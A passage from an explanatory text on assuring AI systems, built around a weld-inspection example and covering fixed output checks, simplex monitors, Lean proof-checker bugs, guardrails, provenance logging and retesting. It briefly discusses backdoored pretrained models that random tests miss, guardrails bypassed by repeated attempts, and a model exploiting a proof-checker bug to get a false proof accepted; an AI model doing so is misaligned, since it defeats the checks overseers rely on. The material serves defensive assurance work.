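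Listing "freeways" as a permitted road type is not enough to define where the car can drive reliably, because a freeway lane can be open in the morning and closed for roadworks by night. The car also has to recognise the closure and stay out, and the May corrections had not made it do so reliably. The department therefore banned the service from freeways and left the rest of it unchanged. KQED reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

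For the weld company, the equivalent of a car in a closure is a report on an aluminium weld that the model clears correctly. The weld is sound, so the miss rate does not change. But the runtime monitor should have sent the report to an engineer, so the company should record a monitor failure even though the model's answer was right.

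## When can a fixed check on each output replace trust in the model?

A fixed check can replace trust in a model when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is right, whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

Engineers can build a system the same way, with a model that proposes answers and a simple program that accepts or rejects them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such a program, called a guard, for tasks where checking a result is simpler than producing it. The assurance case then depends mainly on the guard, which engineers can specify, trace and test like other conventional software.

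A fixed check can work even if the model fails most of the time. Adelard gives the example of an AI system that designs something and needs to produce only one good design among many failures. But the check then has to be very accurate. Suppose 2% of a model's designs are sound, and the check accepts every sound design and one in 1,000 unsound designs. Out of 1,000 designs, it accepts 20 sound ones and about one unsound one, so about one in 21 accepted designs is unsound. If half the designs were sound, the same check would accept only one unsound design for every 1,000 sound ones.

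### Limiting outputs to a safe range

Some checks only keep an output within a range where every value is safe, without judging whether the output is right. According to Adelard, the limit can come from the form of the output, from conventional software that caps it, or from a physical constraint, such as a valve that cannot open beyond a certain flow. If the limit works, the output never leaves the range, but someone still has to show that every value in the range is safe, including every combination of values.

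Suppose an AI system sets the current and travel speed of a welding robot that runs at 25 volts. Software limits the current to 100–140 amps and the speed to 2–5 millimetres per second. The heat put into each millimetre of weld is highest at the top current and lowest speed:

heat = voltage × current / speed = 25 × 140 / 2 = 1,750 joules per millimetre

If the steel can take only 1,500 joules of heat per millimetre, the system can damage it while keeping both the current and the speed in range. The software therefore has to limit the heat as well, for example by raising the speed to at least 2.34 millimetres per second when the current is 140 amps.

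Adelard observes that a random number generator would also be safe behind such a limit. To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, a developer must therefore also show that the AI is preferable to a conventional controller.

This method does not help with the weld reports, because the model can give only two answers and "clear" is unsafe whenever the report describes a defect.

### Handing control to a simpler system

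The safe range for an output often depends on the situation. In the simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor tracks the system's state. The monitor switches control to a simpler, well-understood controller before the system reaches a state where the simpler controller could no longer keep it safe.

Suppose an AI system drives an inspection vehicle with a top speed of 2 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from top speed takes 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres. If the monitor checks the position ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another 0.2 metres before the monitor reacts, so the monitor has to start braking 2.2 metres from a wall. This guarantees that the vehicle will not hit the wall, however badly the AI drives, as long as the position sensor and brakes work and the assumed stopping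 distance is correct. The stopping distance would be longer on a wet floor.

Adelard describes a monitor architecture for AI systems in terms of three regions:

- The safe region contains the conditions in which the system remains safe. For the vehicle, these are the positions and speeds from which it can still stop.
- The effective region contains the conditions in which specifications and tests show that the system works well, such as good lighting.
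- The operational envelope contains the conditions expected in normal use, and should lie inside both of the other regions.

The monitor should intervene when the system is about to become unsafe or ineffective. If a disturbance pushes the vehicle outside its normal conditions, the vehicle may recover without help as long as it is still safe and effective. Besides outputs, the architecture monitors inputs and the model's internal state, such as its confidence.

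The main difficulty is that a monitor strict enough to be safe may remove the benefit of the AI. If the vehicle has to inspect welds within a metre of the wall, the 2.2-metre rule makes it safe but useless. A monitor that also measured speed could let the vehicle get much closer, because at a steady 0.5 metres per second it needs only about 18 centimetres to stop, including the delay. But this monitor would need a second reliable sensor and a more complicated safety analysis. In general, tighter limits are easier to check but let the AI do less useful work.

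A fixed check is easiest to rely on when a few measurements can show whether the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a nuclear reactor, which engineers can protect by measuring a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without a detailed model of the core. An AI agent that can take many kinds of action is much harder to check. Adelard doubts that anyone could list all its possible sequences of actions, let alone the safe ones. Without such a list, a monitor might react only after the system had become unsafe.

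There may also be no simpler system to take over from a language model, since companies tend to use language models where conventional software can't do the job. Adelard therefore expects most handovers to go to a person. The weld company would need enough engineers to read all of its roughly 27 daily reports in full if a faulty update made the check reject everything.

### Testing generated code

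When a language model writes a program, a developer can run automated tests on it before using it. Passing the tests guarantees only that the program gave the expected answers to the test inputs. For the crack-length program, six tests could represent all 501 inputs only because the tester had also read the code.

Instead of relying on reading the code, a developer can sometimes test every input. If the input is a length with 501 possible values, a computer can try them all almost instantly. Three such fields allow 125,751,501 combinations, which would take about three and a half hours at 10,000 tests a second. The check is complete if the program's answer depends only on those fields and the expected answers are right. The developer also has to keep the tests where the model can't edit them. Free text has far too many possible inputs for this method.

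The expected answers can come from an older program that the new one will replace. The company Runtime Verification applied this idea to a parser for video device data that had two memory-safety flaws, recorded 16 years apart. Its process rewrites the parser in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many such errors, and aims to show that the new version behaves like the old one. It then aims to prove that the new version has no memory-safety flaws, because comparing the two versions can't reveal a mistake they share.

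A proof can cover inputs that no test reaches, but it applies only to the stated property and the code it covers. In February 2026 the security company Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries made by CE Labs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) quotes CE Labs' reply that nobody had found bugs in the verified code itself. Even if CE Labs is right, its customers also run the unverified code around the verified code, so an assurance case has to state which code the proof covers.

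### What a proof checker settles

Proof checking in mathematics is the clearest case of a fixed check that can replace trust in a model. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People and AI systems write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. Lean's kernel, a comparatively small program, checks each proof and rejects any step that does not follow.

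On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Proof checkers are good at catching this kind of error because the kernel rejects a step that turns −3 into 3 without justification.

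If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. The reader still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will not accept a proof of it.

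A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally restricted n to numbers that are both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true because no such numbers exist. Lean would accept a very short proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice that it wasn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

Xena counts 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code proved every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could assume that the code proved its main theorem.

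Reading the statement can take much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release with a file listing the main results and the axioms they use. A reader could check the translation into formal language by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The list of axioms matters because an author could otherwise assume the result as an axiom without the reader noticing.

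In other cases, even the statement is very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The definitions needed for the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups take about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of these groups, and considered the existence of a proof the strongest evidence that the statement was right. This is reasonable evidence, because many wrong definitions would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it does not rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier.

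Someone also has to run the checker. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### When the checker is wrong

The guarantee also depends on the kernel, which can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel was missing a check. An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof because of a different bug, which its developers had already fixed.

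The two bugs led to a disagreement about whether independent checkers are useful. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case where one had caught an unsound proof that got past the main kernel. De Moura replied in effect that the false proof needed a separate bug in each checker, so checking twice still helps if both programs are current. Paulson's point is fair, but running a second checker takes little effort compared with the harm of relying on a false theorem, and the up-to-date version of nanoda would have rejected this false proof.

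Lean's developers have since added more checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a consistency proof, which rules out programming mistakes that would let it accept a contradiction. It can check Lean's whole standard mathematics library in about 100 seconds. But de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, acknowledges that the compiler and other software used to build and run con-leche could still have bugs. The developers therefore made a version in Rust, since the same bug is unlikely to affect both. The consistency proof also relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that the underlying set theory is consistent.

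In November 2026, mathematicians used the proof checker con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who created the checker, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). Such exploits are still a concern, because a model that searches for anything a checker will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof.

### The limits of guardrails

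Developers often call the checks around a language model guardrails. A white paper on guardrails from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy describes them as a growing trend in discussions of AI risk. People use the word both for fixed rules and for other models that judge whether an output is acceptable, but only a fixed rule can give a guarantee for every output.

The charity whose AI agent can read donor records and send emails could use either kind. Ordinary code could block every email to an address not on an approved list. This would reliably keep the agent from emailing strangers, but not from sending one donor's details to another donor on the list. To prevent that, the charity might have a second model check each email for confidential information.

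The second model will sometimes be wrong, so the charity has to measure its failure rate too. The National Academies warn that a detector built with machine learning makes its own errors, and that nobody has a clear way to specify a property such as "there is a car in the image". "This email contains nothing confidential" is no easier to specify. Even a good detection rate may not be enough if someone can keep trying. If a guardrail stops 95% of leaks, independently each time, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 64%.

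### Checks on the weld reports

The weld company can guarantee that every report receives a decision by using ordinary code to match report numbers against answers and send any report without a valid answer to an engineer. The company can also require the model to quote a full sentence from each report it clears. If the code can't find that sentence in the report, it sends the report to an engineer. This would catch invented quotations, and the model's reasoning can't affect the check because the code only compares text.

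Neither check shows that the answer is right. Suppose a report reads, "Profile good along weld B9. Cluster of pores near the end of the run." The model could clear the weld and quote only the first sentence. The quotation would be genuine, but the answer would miss the defect.

No simple rule can check whether the model has missed a defect, because the rule would have to recognise every description of a defect, and the company could then use the rule instead of the model. Ordinary code can clear reports made up entirely of approved phrases, such as "no cracks found", so the model would add nothing if a strict monitor let it clear only those. Someone still has to interpret what the inspector wrote in the other reports.

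A fixed check can establish that a single output has a property if engineers can define that property exactly and ordinary code can test for it using the available information. If the property depends on what a report means, or on the condition of the weld itself, the company needs a measured error rate.

| Property | Check on each output | What the company still has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Every report has one valid answer | Compare report numbers and answers | Nothing |
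| The quoted sentence is in the report | Search for the exact text | Nothing |
| An engineer sees every report of a crack longer than 3.0 mm | Search for the length and compare it with 3.0 | How often the search misses a length, such as "four mil" |
| The quotation supports the decision | None | How often it is misleading |
| The model missed no defect | None | The miss rate on defect reports |

The entry "Nothing" in the table assumes that engineers have reviewed and tested the checking code in the conventional way. The fixed checks don't reduce the number of defect reports the company needs for its final test. A model that cleared all 10,000 reports and quoted the first sentence of each would pass both checks in the top two rows but miss all 500 defects.

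## What must be recorded, and what must be retested after a change?

The weld company keeps provenance records to support the claim that the configuration in use is the one it tested. When the configuration changes, the company has to work out which test results still apply. A change that cannot affect the model needs only a small test. A new model or prompt can change the model's answer to any report, so the company has to measure the miss rate again.

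### Three levels of record

| Level | What to record | A question the record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| How developers built the model | Data sources, training code, starting weights, fine-tuning | Did the training data include our test reports? |
| How they evaluated it | Test items and labels, harness version, configuration, every run and score | Which results depend on the label for item 212? |
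| How each output arose | Input, configuration, retrieved documents, raw answer, reviewer's decision | Why did weld D22 go into service? |

Adelard recommends configuration control for anything that could affect the finished system, including the training and test data, the learning algorithm and the training process. Even the order of the training data can significantly affect the model. A company that trains its own model can record all this, but the weld company depends on its supplier for most of the top row.

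In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls for rigorous provenance for all third-party data, models and software. It notes that encouraging suppliers to provide evidence may raise intellectual property issues. An operator can delegate some of the work to a supplier but remains legally accountable.

### One complete output record

The table shows the record for one report that the weld model cleared. The hashes, which the table shortens, are fingerprints of files.

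| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number and time | 6,112; 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Source | Inspector 31, site 2 |
| Exact text sent to the model | "Butt weld D22, carbon steel. Profile even. No cracks or pores found." |
| Model | Version 3.1, weights hash 4be0…7a |
| Prompt | Version 14, hash 9f2c…e1 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, limit of 200 tokens |
| Server | Serving software 2.6, one GPU, model type on file |
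| Retrieved documents | None; the prompt contains the acceptance criteria, revision C |
| Raw answer | "Clear. The report states: 'No cracks or pores found.'" |
| Automatic checks | Quotation found; no crack length above 3.0 mm; report inside the tested envelope |
| Reviewer | Engineer 7 accepted the justification at 11:15, after 9 seconds |
| Final decision | Cleared |
| Supporting evidence | Final test 5, harness version 2.3 |
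| Previous record | Hash c07d…92 |

Suppose someone finds a crack in D22 two years later. The report mentions no crack, so the model did not misread it. Either the inspector missed the crack or it formed afterwards. If the report had mentioned a crack, an engineer could have rerun the model on it in the same configuration, although reproducing the output exactly requires batch-invariant serving software or something equivalent.

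The reviewer's reading time, nine seconds here, is also worth recording because the weld case assumes that engineers read justifications as carefully in daily work as they did in the trial. If the typical reading time falls from 20 seconds to five over a year, the company should doubt that assumption.

The record keeps the exact text sent to the model because the inspector's original may be longer. If the report form cut off the last sentence, a reviewer could find this out only from the text the model received. Storing 10,000 records of 5 kilobytes each takes only 50 megabytes.

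The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Both the provider and the organisation using the system will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Six months would be much too short for the weld company, which should keep each record for as long as the weld is in service.

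### What hashes, signatures and bills of materials prove

A cryptographic hash is a string of characters that software computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of the deployed weights matches the one in the test record, the company has deployed the file it tested.

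A matching hash is no evidence of quality, because a model that misses half of all defects can still match its recorded hash. The hash also covers only one file, so the company needs separate hashes for the prompt and the serving software.

A supplier can show who approved a file by signing its hash with a private key. Customers check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool hashes every file that makes up a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved those exact files. That person may not have tested them, and may have stolen the key.

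Hashes can also protect the company's own log. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so if someone edits record 6,112, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 6,113. An employee with full access could recalculate every later hash to hide the edit. The company can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its outside assessor every week.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software in a system. Two open formats for these lists are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, which has had profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, which has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5. If researchers find that someone has tampered with a public dataset, a company with these lists can quickly search for every system that used it. The search will miss any system whose supplier left the dataset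 off the list, and an automated format check won't detect the omission.

A parts list does not show how the parts relate to each other. PROV, a provenance model that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, records these relationships by linking entities (such as files and results), activities (such as a test run) and agents (people, organisations or software). In the weld case, a named engineer was responsible for a test run that used the model, the prompt and 628 defect reports to generate a result. If someone later finds a wrong label on one of the reports, the company can follow the links from that report to every result that used it. PROV organises statements about what happened but does not verify them.

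### Models that the customer cannot inspect

Many pretrained models come without adequate records of their code or training data. Adelard warns that such a model could contain an accidental or malicious backdoor that makes it misbehave in specific circumstances. Adelard still considers pretrained models reasonable for many lower-hazard uses, where training a model from scratch would take more effort than the risk justifies. In these cases, the user should have enough detail about the training data to show that it is relevant to the task.

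The weld company probably won't get that detail from the supplier of a general-purpose language model. The company's own tests can measure ordinary misses, but 628 random defect reports are very unlikely to contain the trigger for a backdoor. The fixed check that sends long cracks to an engineer would still work, because it does not depend on the model.

If the model runs on the provider's servers, the company cannot hash the weights, but it can log the version name the provider reports and rerun a fixed set of reports every day. If the provider replaces the model without notice and the new one answers 2% of reports differently, a set of 150 reports gives the company a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. Hosted models also vary from run to run, so some changed answers will be false alarms, and a day without changes doesn't prove the model is the same.

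Researchers are working on stronger evidence. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers, and FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes three ways to prove which model a provider is running:

- **Trusted hardware.** A protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, records what software runs there. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that the user gets this information from the chip itself instead of from the company that operates it. The user has to trust the chip's maker, and the protection against sophisticated physical attacks is usually limited.
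- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** The provider proves mathematically that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than producing the output, though researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years.
- **Recomputation.** Someone reruns logged inputs and compares the outputs. Differences in rounding can make honest outputs fail to match, a problem that a prototype from Roy Rinberg at Harvard aims to overcome.

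Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that links outputs to a specific set of weights. But many methods for doing this are not ready for large-scale use, and current trusted hardware is generally unsuitable for the largest models. For now, the weld company has to rely on its contract with the provider and its daily reruns.

### Audrey Tang's proposal for public replay

AI companies often publish safety test results that outsiders can't check. In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a remedy in *Safety cases we can check together*. Tang points out that the "Model 4.5" people use today may differ from the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow. Makers of operating systems already handle this by publishing a hash for each component.

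The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in the name of each deployed model and makes its outputs repeatable.
2. It runs the published safety tests in a trusted execution environment, which records complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. It places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a schedule for releasing it, for example once public models are stronger on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and replay the tests.

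In the meantime, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the escrowed model gave particular answers.

This would give outsiders much better evidence that the tested model is the deployed one. Its main weakness is that people may rely on the test results for years before anyone can replay them. A developer could also rehearse the tests in private and record an official run only when it expected to pass. And replay can confirm the answers without showing whether the questions were well chosen.

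### Does every change need a full retest?

Two nuclear safety documents appear to conflict on when a change requires complete revalidation. In March 2026, Adelard wrote that any change to the inputs of the training process is likely to require complete revalidation of the model. In April, ONR, which had commissioned Adelard's work, found that "not every change requires complete revalidation".

When engineers update a conventional system, they work out which components the change affects and retest those. Adelard argues that they can't do this reliably with a learned model, because retraining can change any answer. Changes elsewhere in the system or its surroundings can also make the old training and test data unsuitable. Adelard concludes that some AI systems may be practical to maintain only if they rarely change.

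ONR recommends that operators define an impact assessment, proportionate to the risk, to decide whether a change affects the system's inputs, data quality, model behaviour or later safety functions. ONR bases this recommendation on discussions of two uses of image-analysis models, and its report is not a formal regulatory position.

Most of the disagreement between Adelard and ONR arises because they cover different kinds of change. Adelard's rule covers changes to training, while ONR includes every upgrade, maintenance job and shift in the data. Where they overlap, Adelard has the better argument, because nobody can predict how a retrained model will behave by reading the new training data. An impact assessment is much more reliable when engineers can show from the system's design that a change does not affect the model.

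| Change to the weld system | What it can affect | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| A new phrase in the fixed list that sends reports to an engineer | Only which reports an engineer reads | The list, with conventional tests |
| A report form that allows longer entries | The reports the model receives | The length check, and the miss rate on longer reports |
| An update to the serving software | Any answer, though probably few | Archived reports, then a full test unless there is strong evidence of no effect |
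| A new prompt | Any answer | The miss rate, on fresh reports |
| A new model | Any answer, justification or confidence score | The miss rate, the monitor's use of confidence scores, and the trial with engineers |
| A standard that lowers the permitted crack length to 2.5 mm | Which answers are right | Labels, prompt and fixed check, then the miss rate |

Changes to the serving software are the hardest to judge. Suppose the company reruns 500 archived defect reports after an update and no answer changes. By the zero-failure rule, it can claim with 95% confidence that the update changes the answer on at most 0.6% of such reports. That could still mean three extra misses a year, when the target allows five in total. With 2,500 archived defect reports, the limit would fall to about 0.12%, or fewer than one extra miss a year.

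A full test of a new prompt takes at least seven months of fresh defect reports. Meanwhile, the company can keep the old version in service and run the new one on the same reports in the background. If the provider withdraws the old model before the test is finished, engineers will have to read every report themselves. Before building an assurance case around a version, the company should therefore ask the provider how long that version will remain available.

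Some retesting should happen even if nobody has knowingly changed anything. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Defense Department, calls for revalidation at regular intervals or after specified events, and makes any declaration of assurance conditional on this continuing.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved before they make them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what such a plan should contain for a device that uses AI:

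- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them
- an assessment of their impact

The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. In a December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA divided the methods into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and included a section on tracing each planned change to its methods. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

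The weld company could agree a similar plan with its assessor. The plan might allow new defect terms in the prompt if the revised version flags all of 299 fresh defect reports and raises the number of unnecessary flags by no more than 5%. If the revised version failed either test, the company would keep the old prompt.

The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A prompt with a 1% miss rate passes the 299-report test about 5% of the time. If the company tried six such prompts, each on fresh reports, the chance of at least one passing would be 26%. An assessor who saw only the successful test could not know about the other five.

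Most makers of AI devices do not use these plans, according to a study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues described in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The study calls this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised between April and June 2026. The records for 12 of them (14%) mentioned a plan.

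Low use does not show that the plans work badly. One possible reason is that makers cannot describe future changes precisely enough. The weld company would face this serious obstacle if its supplier replaced the whole model, because nobody could describe the new model's behaviour in advance. A plan could still specify the tests that any replacement must pass.

### Comparing two versions on the same reports

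Before it starts a full test, the company can run the old and new versions on the same archived reports. Suppose it does this with 1,000 reports:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 968 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 16 |

The old version gets 20 reports wrong and the new one 28. The 984 reports on which both are right or both are wrong do not help to decide which version is better, so the comparison depends on the other 16. If the versions were equally good, each of these 16 would be as likely to be a new failure as a new fix, like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer fixes is:

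(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ = 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.038

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one, two, three or four fixes among 16 changes. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. This is an exact McNemar test. Treating the 20 and 28 errors as coming from unrelated sets of reports would give a p-value of about 0.24, so pairing makes the comparison more sensitive.

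The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold, but this does not show that the new version is just as good. The 95% confidence interval for the share of changes that make an answer worse runs from 48% to 93%, so the versions could be about equal or the new one could be clearly worse.

An engineer therefore still has to read the 12 new failures. Seven might contain the phrase "cold lap", a defect in which weld metal overlaps the plate without fusing to it. The new version would then have a specific fault that the company could add to its failure catalogue, and four unrelated fixes would not make up for it. The 12 could instead be sound welds that the model now flags, which would waste some time but leave no defect in service.

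If the model's answers vary between runs, some of the 16 changes may be due to chance. The company can measure this by running the old version twice. If ten answers differ between those two runs, 16 changes between versions are much less surprising.

### Monitoring after release

After the company releases a new version, it has to check that the model works as well in use as it did in the tests. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, gathered the difficulties from three NIST workshops and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories:

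| Category | Example for the weld model |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the miss rate stay within the target? |
| Operation | Does every report get an answer? |
| Human factors | Do engineers still read the justifications? |
| Security | Is anyone wording reports to get past the model? |
| Compliance | Do the logs meet legal requirements? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are inspectors losing the skill to judge welds? |

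Functionality is hard to monitor because correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. The weld company learns whether a report was correctly cleared only if someone reinspects the weld. At the target rate, about one cleared report in 1,900 describes a defect, so reinspecting 200 randomly chosen welds with cleared reports would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. The company will usually notice a change in the reports, or in the share that the model flags, long before it can measure a change in the miss rate.

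Rao and colleagues also found problems with the records. Logs may be scattered across several systems, and customers often can't see enough of a supplier's model to explain a change in its behaviour. Detailed logs can also threaten privacy. The weld record uses a number instead of the inspector's name, but the site and time could still identify the person. The company should restrict access to these fields and remove them from copies it sends outside.

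The workshops and papers show what practitioners worry about, but not how often each problem leads to harm. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the published literature, which may mean researchers have neglected them.

### Cases that update themselves

An assurance case can go out of date as soon as someone changes the system. *AssuranceOps*, from the international assurance company DNV, proposes updating the case with every release. Each change or newly detected problem would prompt a review of the claims it affects. Teams would retest only those claims and reuse the remaining evidence. The idea is sensible, but DNV offers no measurements of how well it works.

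*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Xiaofei Zhao, 2026) describes how software could do much of this automatically. Each claim becomes a small record containing the property, a description, how the property is measured, the measured value, the conditions and the evidence. The evidence includes a hash of the file the claim is about. When a file changes, the software traces which claims depend on it and rechecks only those. It then applies a fixed policy to allow or block the release.

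Zhao demonstrates a prototype with a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The collection starts with 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and the developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software calculates the new accuracy without another test:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is right for the collection but may be wrong for its users. If half of their questions concern the new documents, the material behind the answers is only 87.5% accurate on average. Another of Zhao's rules combines two models by taking the lower of their scores as a cautious estimate, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. But if the combined system is right only when both models are, 0.6 is its highest possible score, and the true score could be as low as 0.4. Automatic calculation therefore saves time only if someone has checked that each rule suits the system.

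Automatic responses have the same difficulty. In the demonstration, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5% in use, probably because users have begun asking about topics the documents barely cover. Under the policy, the system sends an alert above 3% and restores the previous version above 4%. But the previous version may be no better on those topics, so restoring it might not fix the problem.

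Zhao recognises that some judgments have no simple measure, and suggests that a release should also wait for an expert's signed review. This safeguard is useful if the expert has time to examine the evidence. An engineer who receives 20 automatic passes a week may sign the next one without reading it, and the release would then have a signed review even though no expert had checked the evidence.

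Software that watches files also can't detect when an assumption about the world stops being true. The weld company's miss rate is valid only if the test reports are a fair sample of future ones. If the company hires 12 new inspectors who write in a different style, every hash will still match, but the evidence may no longer apply. The company should list such events in the case and make someone responsible for reporting them.

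The weld company could reasonably let software withdraw approval but not grant it, because a mistaken automatic approval could put defective welds into service before anyone looked at the evidence. After a false alarm, engineers would have to read about 27 full reports a day until someone resolved it.

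## How much explanation does a person need to check an output?

A person checking an output needs enough information to judge its correctness in less time than redoing the task would take. They do not need to know how the model produced it. For example, an engineer can check a weld decision by reading "undercut 0.3 mm, limit 0.5 mm".

Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. The weld company's assurance case therefore can't rely on its engineers to catch wrong clearances until the company has measured how many they catch.

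### Finding the cause and checking the answer

A developer investigating a failure wants to know what caused it, to fix it and predict where it will happen again. This takes a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the output. An engineer approving a single decision only wants to know whether the decision is right.

A printout of all the numbers inside a model would be a perfectly faithful account of how it reached an output, but it would not help the engineer check that output. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons afterwards. Those reasons are not a faithful account, but they may still show that the answer is right if someone else can check each step.

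Adelard's definition of explainability includes information that helps an operator confirm an output and information that helps diagnose a problem. Adelard also considers current AI unable to explain meaningfully why it produced a particular output. If so, helping people check outputs is a more realistic aim than explaining why the model produced them.

### When an explanation saves work

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. A person has to search the maze to find out whether any path leads to the exit, but if an AI draws a path, the person can trace it in seconds. The AI can help even if it is often wrong, because the person will notice when a path runs through a wall.

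Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier experiments to see when a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But a medical education review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that people defer to AI more as its outputs become harder to check.

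A cleared weld report is hard to review for the same reason that it is hard to prove the maze has no way out. Drawing one path to the exit proves that there is a way out, but reaching one dead end does not prove that there is none. Similarly, one quoted sentence can prove that a report mentions a crack, but a reviewer must read the whole report to confirm that it mentions no defect. The weld model's flags are therefore easy to check, but its clearances, which include all of its dangerous mistakes, are hard to check.

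An explanation may also save no time. An engineer who reads four words a second needs three seconds to read a 12-word report and 7.5 seconds to read a 30-word justification. For short reports, the company should just show the engineer the report.

For some questions, no explanation from an AI can settle the answer. For example, nobody can verify today whether a prisoner will reoffend after release.

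### Two explanations of one cleared report

Suppose an inspector writes, "Butt weld E31, carbon steel. Profile even. Undercut 0.3 mm deep over 20 mm, north side. No cracks or pores found." Undercut is a groove melted into the plate beside the weld, and in this example the company accepts it up to 0.5 mm deep. The model correctly clears the report. It could justify the decision in either of these ways:

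- **Inadequate:** "Clear. The weld has a good profile and the inspector reported no significant defects."
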